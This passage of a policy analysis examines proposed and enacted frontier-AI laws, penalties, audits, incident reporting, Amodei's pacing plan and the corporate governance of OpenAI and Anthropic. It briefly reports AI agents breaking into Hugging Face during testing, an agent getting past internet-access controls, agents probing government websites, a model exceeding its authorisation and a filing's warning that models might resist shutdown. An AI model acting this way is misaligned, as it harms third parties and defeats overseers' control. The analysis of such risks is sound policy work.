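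The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies that broke the rules would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill also restricts systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans or helping to design biological weapons. Read literally, this restriction might apply to some models already on sale, since current chatbots can deceive people.

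Such a rule is easier to enforce than a duty of care. The department would only have to prove that a company trained a large model without permission, not that it was careless, and data centres big enough for such training are hard to hide. A company could still evade the rule by training abroad, or by reaching the same capability with fewer than 10^25 operations. It could also argue that its system falls just short of the definition of superintelligence.

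An approval is only as reliable as the tests behind it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a weaker plan, in which CAISI, the US government's AI-testing centre, would evaluate every model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the rule would have little force unless the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Sanders and Casar avoid this problem by keeping the pause in place until their department is ready. That gives companies a reason to want a well-staffed regulator, but a government could also stop AI altogether by never fully staffing the department.

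The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count, but they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Some supporters of regulation also have doubts. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured approach. Casar said some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

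### Independent audits

Illinois has enacted the first American law requiring outside audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally, and update it every year. Those that earned more than $500m the year before must also hire an independent third party to audit their compliance annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

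Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change under SB 315 as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work as intended. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $1m for a first violation and up to $3m for each later one, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*.

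The audit checks whether a company followed the safety plan it wrote itself, so a company could pass without lying by promising little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi alleges that Anthropic already has a compliance framework written for California's law and a separate safety policy that it treats as the real one. He sees no easy way to specify a risk report that a determined company could not game.

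The company also chooses and pays its auditor, and there is good evidence from other industries that this can make audits less reliable. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants and published it in 2013. Auditors whom the plants chose and paid kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

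Credit ratings show a similar pattern. In 1974, Standard & Poor's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead of the investors who buy them. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared its ratings with those the same bonds received from Moody's, which already charged issuers. Standard & Poor's ratings had been lower than Moody's, but rose to match them after the change.

Neither study concerns AI. AI auditors would have to judge capabilities, which nobody measures as reliably as smoke from a chimney. This probably makes the problem worse, because a lenient judgement is harder to expose. Illinois could reduce the problem by assigning auditors from a pool and paying them out of a levy on developers. The federal FRONTIER Act would have the government license auditors, but that would not be enough if companies could still pick the most lenient one.

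### Incident reports

A regulator learns about most failures only if the company reports them. On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. The Act would impose civil penalties for violations and give the government emergency authority to stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors did not announce a reporting deadline or penalty amounts, and are still asking experts for advice on the text.

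State laws set different deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. Illinois will give developers 72 hours to notify the state's emergency agency and attorney general. California allows 15 days, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours for the most urgent dangers.

A reporting law can miss serious events if it defines an incident too narrowly. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a company to slow or shut down a system. But an incident must be reported only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and involves a system that the company offers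 to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face attack began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. A company could also avoid reporting risky internal work by describing it as a test.

The term is hard to define well. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies had to report.

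Even under a good definition, a company may prefer to stay silent. If it expects reporting an incident to cost it more than $1m in lost sales and lawsuits, the Illinois fine for a first violation gives it no financial reason to report. Concealment is risky when an outside victim, such as Hugging Face, can announce the incident, but much easier when the incident never leaves the company's own computers. The regulator then depends on employees willing to speak up, or on having its own people inside the company.

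### Fines under the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance and can demand documents, test the model and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

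Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers under Article 101, up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. It can fine a provider that breaks its duties intentionally or negligently, gives misleading information or refuses access to a model. These duties apply mainly to models that companies place on the European market, so it is doubtful whether they cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research. A company could also release a model elsewhere first and bring it to Europe later.

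Suppose the illustrative company has a yearly turnover of $50bn and so faces a maximum fine of $1.5bn. That equals its net gain from not waiting ($2bn less an expected loss of $0.5bn), so the fine deters it only if it is certain to be caught and to pay the maximum. If the chance of that is 50%, the expected fine is $0.75bn and the company proceeds. If the chance is 10%, the fine would have to be $15bn, or 30% of turnover, to deter it.

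American penalties are much smaller. The Kill Switch Act would impose up to $2m a day for ordinary violations and up to $20m a day for defying an emergency order, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. The draft Great American AI Act has penalties of up to $1m a day, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes in comparing it with state laws. The effect on the illustrative company would be as follows:

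| Penalty | Cost to the company | What it would take to make the company wait |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1m | A fine 1,500 times larger, even if punishment is certain |
| Great American AI Act draft | $1m a day | 1,500 days of fines |
| Kill Switch Act, defying an order | $20m a day | 75 days of fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | $1.5bn | Certainty of the maximum fine |
| Dissolution under the Sanders–Casar bill | $50bn, if the owners lose everything | A 3% chance of being caught |

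Small fines can still enforce duties that are cheap to perform. If a company would save $200,000 by not writing a report, a $1m fine makes writing it the cheaper choice as long as the chance of being caught is above 20%. The Illinois penalties suit this kind of paperwork, which can reveal dangers that other laws address, but the penalties cannot by themselves change a release decision worth billions.

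The illustrative company would wait even without a fine if it believed all its rivals would wait. A moderate fine that every company expects to deter its rivals could therefore work better than a severe one that nobody expects the government to impose.

Prison terms punish the executives who make the decision, who cannot pass a sentence on to shareholders or an insurer. This makes prison useful against companies too poor to pay for the harm they might cause. But prosecutors would have to prove an individual's guilt. The Standard reports that the 20-year maximum applies to people who recklessly breach certain provisions, and that others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A court might be reluctant to find recklessness when experts disagree about how dangerous a model is, and would probably be more reluctant to dissolve a company that millions of people use.

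### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei, whose company would be subject to any such law, published his own plan on 30 November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements that legislation should contain: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first and believes companies can build it safely. But he thinks developers now have to slow down enough to do so.

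Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. This would cover the Hugging Face case, which the Kill Switch Act might miss. Government agencies or licensed third parties would then test the model for dangers such as helping with biological weapons or escaping human control. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column that lists the proposals in detail, notes that the government could block internal use as well as release, subject to a defined administrative process.

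Evaluators would work inside each company, as bank supervisors do inside banks, with the same access as employees. They could come from the government or from private organisations it licenses. This would help with the reporting problem, because a company would find it harder to hide an incident from people who work in the building. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such access, but Zvi argues that neither has fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

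The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their own successors. Amodei suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the delay, and safety work would probably get narrow exceptions. He compares the delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Because every American developer would wait, none would lose business to another by waiting, although a foreign developer might gain.

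Under the last principle, an agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It could then block a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if the danger was not imminent. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He would also leave companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they had complied with every rule, and would let states go further than federal law in most areas.

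Anthropic has begun to follow parts of Amodei's plan. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, which is far less than Amodei wants the law to require, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called the delay "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

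Many safety advocates think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said that nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the speed limit in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers kept using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had earlier written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, so the calculation suggests that 60 to 90 days would be too short by his own standard. The estimate depends on one model of a process that has never happened, and it covers only the waiting period. Under the last principle, an agency could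 hold an AI model back for longer.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to regulating one model at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies might continue as before with official approval. Their objection applies equally to the approval stage of the Sanders–Casar bill, but not to its ban or its pause. It is a serious criticism of relying on tests alone, but tests can still identify some clearly dangerous models.

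Other critics doubt that Anthropic will fight for what Amodei proposes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with much of the essay but said the company had so far supported only one federal bill, which did none of what the essay describes. That bill, a draft from October, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1bn in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Amodei has since promised to make passing the five principles one of his top priorities, but Anthropic's support for a specific bill would be better evidence of its commitment than the essay.

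Some critics consider Amodei's plan dangerous because it gives the state too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei discussed at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. Hot Air argues that the law would bind only American developers, while Chinese developers kept publishing models almost as good. Amodei answers that tighter export controls would preserve the American lead and give companies room to be careful, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The plan therefore depends partly on export controls, which are separate from the safety law.

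### Do licences protect the companies already in front?

Le Pogam also warned that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. Regulation can shut out smaller companies because much of its cost is fixed. If audits and reports cost $10m a year, they would use up 0.02% of a large company's $50bn revenue, but half of a start-up's $20m revenue.

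Supporters of regulation reply that thresholds spare small companies. In Illinois the start-up would not need an audit until its revenue exceeded $500m, and the same $10m would then be at most 2% of revenue. The Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that took more than $100m of computing to train and earned at least $500m in the previous year. This reply is largely convincing for audits and incident reports.

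It is less convincing for licences, because the company most likely to challenge the leaders is not small. The Sanders–Casar pause would stop developers from deploying unreleased systems above the threshold, but not models they had already released. A well-funded newcomer would have nothing to sell while established companies kept their customers. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require even small companies to get a charter from a new federal authority, and Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1bn or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies with experienced lobbyists would have an advantage in getting that approval. But Jayapal would also separate AI companies from those that own the infrastructure, which would weaken some of today's largest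 firms.

The choice of threshold requires a trade-off between fairness to newcomers and containment. A revenue threshold exempts a laboratory that has billions from investors but no product, even if its model is as dangerous as any other. A compute threshold would include that laboratory, but it goes out of date. Hot Air relays the complaint that Anthropic's sample legislation defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations, when today's leading models use about 10^27. A threshold at 1% of the leading models' compute would cover many companies that are not competing at the frontier. Raising the threshold is easy, and *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a power to do so. But developers also learn to do more with the same computing power, so a threshold that rises too fast would exempt models that were considered dangerous a few years earlier.

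Some protection of incumbents may reduce the danger, since Armstrong and colleagues found that adding competitors usually increased the risk of disaster. But that is a poor reason to let incumbents draft the rules, because a government that wants fewer companies at the frontier can limit the number openly and put conditions on those that remain.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have faced a smaller version of the same problem for two decades. A customer sends a genetic sequence and receives the molecule by post, so somebody could order parts of a dangerous virus. A careful seller compares each order with sequences of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. It pays for software and for biologists to examine suspicious matches, many of which turn out to be harmless. A rival that does not screen saves this money, delivers faster and may win the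 customer.

Several large manufacturers agreed on a common screening standard in 2009, when they founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The group estimates that its members account for roughly 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This shows that some companies will voluntarily accept the cost of screening, perhaps because a disaster would ruin the whole industry. But a buyer with bad intentions can still avoid the standard if even one company outside the group is willing to sell to them.

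The United States first relied on voluntary guidance, issued in 2010. Under a framework the White House published in 2024, scientists with federal funding would instead have to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that screened. Suppose a seller with $100m in sales saves $2m by not screening and earns a 10% profit on each sale. If federally funded laboratories account for $30m of its sales, it would lose $3m in profit by refusing to screen, so it screens. If they account for only $15m, it would lose $1.5m, less than the $2m it saves, so it has no financial reason to screen. A funding condition therefore puts strong pressure on sellers when the government pays for much of the demand, but little on those with mainly private or foreign customers.

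In May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the office missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still called for institutions with federal research funding to use only sellers that screen. The United Kingdom published voluntary guidance for sellers and buyers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require companies selling in the EU to screen. The requirement would affect even sellers whose customers receive no public money, because refusing to screen would shut them out of the whole European market.

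Tests have shown that a seller can have a screening policy and still miss dangerous orders. In a test reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. In a 2025 study led by Microsoft, scientists used AI to redesign known toxins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

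Reading the companies' policies would not have revealed either weakness. A regulator could place disguised orders and withdraw approval from sellers that filled them. Government testers could similarly try to defeat an AI developer's safeguards without warning, which would be a harder test than an annual audit of whether the developer has followed its own plan.

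## Company structures that put purpose beside profit

Fines and damages make a release more expensive, but a company's directors still decide on behalf of its shareholders. Some AI companies have tried to change who decides, or what directors may consider, so that the company can wait even when waiting loses money. Suleyman's hybrid companies are one version of this idea, but his attempt to build one at DeepMind failed. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted structures that give their directors more freedom to hold back, though outsiders have little power to make them use that freedom.

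### What directors owe shareholders

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. Directors may spend company money on other people if this plausibly benefits shareholders in the long run. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at the classified-advertising site Craigslist. The company's two controlling shareholders had openly justified the defence as protecting the site's community from the pursuit of profit. The court held that a for-profit company cannot adopt a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders.

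Directors of ordinary companies still have considerable discretion, because courts rarely second-guess a decision by informed directors with no personal stake. The illustrative company would give up a net $1.5bn by waiting. Its directors could defend the delay as a way to keep customers' trust, and a court would probably accept that. They would risk losing mainly if they admitted to sacrificing shareholders' money to benefit strangers.

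The duty is stricter when a company is for sale, because directors must then usually seek the best price. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, cites an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter in 2022 than the company's advisers thought it was worth, the directors could not have refused merely because they considered him the wrong owner.

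A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. In the illustrative case, directors could lawfully give up the $1.5bn to spare the public $9.5bn of expected harm, and could give that as their reason. But the law does not specify how much weight each interest should get, so directors who considered the danger and released the model anyway would very probably be within the law too.

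Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance these interests, although people the company harms may still have ordinary claims for damages. The shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2m worth, whichever is less. At the price of Anthropic's recent share offering, 2% of the company would be worth about $22bn, while $2m would buy about 24,000 shares. Going public has therefore let many more investors sue, but they could as easily sue over too much caution as too little.

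Directors of a public benefit corporation must send shareholders a statement on the public benefit only every two years and need not publish it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. In the same article, Jill Fisch, a business law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, says people disagree about what socially responsible AI means. That disagreement makes it hard to prove that directors ignored the company's purpose. Unless the company's charter requires more, shareholders with a simple majority of the voting shares can also convert it into an ordinary corporation.

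Because the form leaves so much to directors, it matters who appoints them. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic ended up with very different arrangements:

| Company | Who appoints the board | What its overseers can block | Who can change the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Google, as owner | Nothing against Google's wishes | Google |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | The release of a model, through a safety committee | The company and the foundation, after notifying two attorneys general |
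| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven directors, one of them subject to a committee's consent; the founders control the other three seats | Nothing directly, but the trust can remove directors it elected | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve the trust |

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to promise that nobody would use their technology for military purposes and to create an ethics board to oversee it. Google never published the board's membership. Mustafa Suleyman and his co-founders then spent years seeking more independence. *The Coming Wave* describes a plan to make DeepMind a "global interest company" with a board of trustees separate from the directors who ran the business. Google would have remained an investor and customer.

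Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that May. By then Suleyman had left DeepMind for a post at Google. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to compete better with OpenAI.

DeepMind's founders had little leverage because they had already sold the company to Google. Before the sale they could have refused Google's money, but afterwards they needed its consent to any new structure, and Google had little reason to give up control of a laboratory it was paying for. DeepMind's experience shows how hard it is to add independence later, but not how Suleyman's trustees would have behaved.

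### OpenAI's non-profit and the return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, but capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit, whose board controlled the company. In principle, a cap weakens the incentive to gamble on enormous profits. But with a cap of 100 times, someone who invested $10m could still make $1bn, so the cap had little effect on most decisions.

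On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no vote. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86bn. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

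The episode shows that a board can have full legal authority and still lose if the staff and the supplier of computing power are willing to go elsewhere. Citing it as proof that money defeats safety, as people often do, goes too far, because a law firm's review in 2024 found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its non-profit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the plan because they oversee charities' assets. After talks with both, OpenAI dropped the proposal to end the non-profit's control in May 2025. A recapitalisation in October removed the profit caps and turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and dismiss the directors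 and received about 26% of the shares.

The attorneys general set conditions that go well beyond ordinary public benefit law. On matters of safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can require precautions or stop a release, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board. The attorneys general must also receive notice of major governance changes. This is the best example so far of an outside authority making a company's purpose binding.

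Most directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board, so they largely oversee themselves. The foundation is a charity that is supposed to restrain OpenAI, but its stake in the company, worth about $130bn at the recapitalisation, gives it a strong interest in the share price. The conditions in the agreement could also change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it because the structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation.

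### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, tried to avoid this conflict of interest by giving power to people with no financial stake. The five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose their own successors. The trust holds one share, which lets it elect directors but pays nothing, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public.

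The trust elects four of the seven directors, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove one of the four. Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control this committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single shareholder controls. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's power to elect most of the board qualifies Anthropic for this exemption, which the company has used to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. She therefore has a say in who fills the fourth seat, which the trust needs for its majority.

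The trust has had little time to use its power. Its appointees first became a majority of the board in April 2026, according to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. One of them resigned in May. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the seat was still empty in October, which left the board with three trust appointees and three other directors, and chief executive Dario Amodei could break a tie.

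Even with a full board, the trustees cannot stop a release or dismiss Amodei themselves. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected, which could take too long if the dispute concerned a model due out next week.

The newsletter AI Lab Watch warned early on that shareholders could apparently overrule Anthropic's trust under terms the company had not published. Since the share offering, dissolving the trust has required the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority of the voting shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could therefore unite against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. Because any one founder could block the dissolution, the trust is fairly safe from outside investors but much less safe from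 a united management.

In 2023, OpenAI employees had to threaten to resign to overrule the board. Anthropic employees hold special shares that carry votes on a few matters, so they may be able to do something similar by voting. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the terms as allowing founders and employees together to overrule Anthropic's trust. He adds that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

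### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with a reliance on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

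Anthropic's new policy no longer commits the company to pause if a rival is close behind. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone while its rivals continue at full speed loses business and influence, and the danger remains. Gan's model supports part of this argument, because in it one laboratory slowing down achieves much less than a common rule. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, leaders take the least care when a rival is close behind.

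Anthropic's structure did not prevent the change. The policy allowed the board to amend it after consulting the trust, and the trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board. A shareholder would have struggled to win a lawsuit, because a board can decide that continuing to compete serves humanity. According to Common Dreams, Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a statement of intent, which the company could revise as it revised the earlier pledge.

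In the same month that it dropped the pledge, Anthropic kept another commitment at considerable cost by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Negotiations collapsed and the government designated the company a supply chain risk, according to NPR. The refusal is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up money for a principle. Fear of regulation cannot explain it, because the government was demanding fewer restrictions, though concern for the company's reputation among employees and customers may have contributed.

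### What companies gave up in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Press Trust of India reported that this followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past controls on its internet access. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

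OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The training pauses were probably due in large part to legal risk. OpenAI had already harmed another company, and a second incident would have looked reckless in court if it had changed nothing. It also needed to keep the trust of the attorneys general who had approved its recapitalisation. It may have shelved the model for commercial reasons alone, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. According to the French technology site Clubic, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that companies have a strong incentive to fix such behaviour because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. His argument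 works for faults that customers notice, but not for dangers that fall mainly on other people.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in starting to train its next model is harder to explain by legal pressure, because no accident of comparable size forced it. The company spent the time looking for security flaws, which protected the public but also its own trade secrets. Its existing models kept earning money, so the delay cost it only any extra revenue the new model would have earned in those weeks. Amodei announced the delay while campaigning for a law that would also slow his rivals, and the delay made his case more credible. Purpose was probably one motive, but the delay also served the company's interests.

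Anthropic had similarly limited access in April to Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major software. It released a related model with extra safeguards in June. Gadinis told NPR that the founders and the trust agreed on that delay when they felt they were ahead. None of these cases shows what either company would do if caution meant falling behind a rival for a year.

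### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company priced them at $83, and the offering raised a record $81.3bn. Technology companies including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26bn of shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The price rose more than 34% on the first day, valuing Anthropic at around $2tn, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

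Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to discount the stock. There was no obvious sign of this, perhaps because investors doubt that the company's purpose will cost them much.

Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, who jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters. If the company that holds this share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share expires, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, making it harder for a new shareholder majority to take control quickly.

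Anthropic warned investors that its purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at the expense of near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The warning helps protect its managers, because investors who bought shares after it can hardly claim they were deceived if the company delays. But Anthropic also said it could not assure investors that it would achieve its purpose, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes.

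Anthropic's IPO filing contains more than 90 pages of risks. The company acknowledges that advanced AI could pose existential risks, that models might resist being shut down, and that it might be unable to insure against the damage from a catastrophe. If models help build their successors, new ones could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These disclosures protect Anthropic against investors' claims that it hid the danger, but they could hurt it in a negligence case, where it would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen such harm.

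OpenAI also filed preliminary paperwork in June but has not published a prospectus, so the governance terms it would offer investors are unknown. In September, Altman said the offering would not happen before 2027 and called the present an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Clubic reports that he linked the delay to growing worries about safety. But in June, Dina (2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*) had reported that he was holding out for a higher valuation, so safety may not have been the only reason. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that the company would probably be ready to go public in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*).

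### Can a purpose withstand investors?

Sceptics argue that no structure can hold back investors once enough money is at stake. Investors without votes can still sell their shares, which can lower the price and hurt the people who run the company. Each Anthropic founder owns more than $20bn of stock, so a 5% fall would cost each at least $1bn on paper. They have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal loss to about $200m. Most employees have made no such promise, and many cannot sell most of their shares for up to 180 days.

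Anthropic's suppliers may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. The company has committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8bn due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. Its revenue over those 12 months would be about $68bn at the third quarter's rate. It can afford a delay, because it had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments even before the offering. But it cannot pay the full $895bn without enormous growth, and a long pause would put that growth at risk.

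Defenders of these structures reply that managers who want to be careful need more protection from shareholders than an ordinary company offers. Michael Dorff of the University of California at Los Angeles says in HeadTopics that the benefit corporation lets sincere companies pursue a mission without fear of being sued. This is partly convincing, but while the founders hold 50.1% of the vote, they can already resist investors who want them to hurry. The legal form will matter more after they leave, or if somebody offers to buy the company.

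The same protection also shields managers who want to go faster. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, also quoted by HeadTopics, accepts that this structure could help a company balance safety against growth, but objects that Anthropic's version gives shareholders no way to hold the seven founders to account. The Delaware and California conditions on OpenAI are a better model in this respect because public officials can enforce them. Anthropic could similarly let an outside authority enforce a specific promise to pause, which would make the promise much harder to withdraw.

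Such a promise would still bind only one company. According to Clubic, Roger Alford, a former senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, believes the laboratories want permission to coordinate because they do not want to slow down alone while their rivals continue at full speed.

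## Agreements between competitors and competition law

AI companies that do not want to slow down alone could agree to slow down together. But competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on how much they will produce or how quickly they will improve their products, even if their motives are good. Companies can usually share information about dangers lawfully, but an agreement on when to release new models carries much more legal risk, and only Congress could remove most of that risk.

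### Why companies need promises from their rivals

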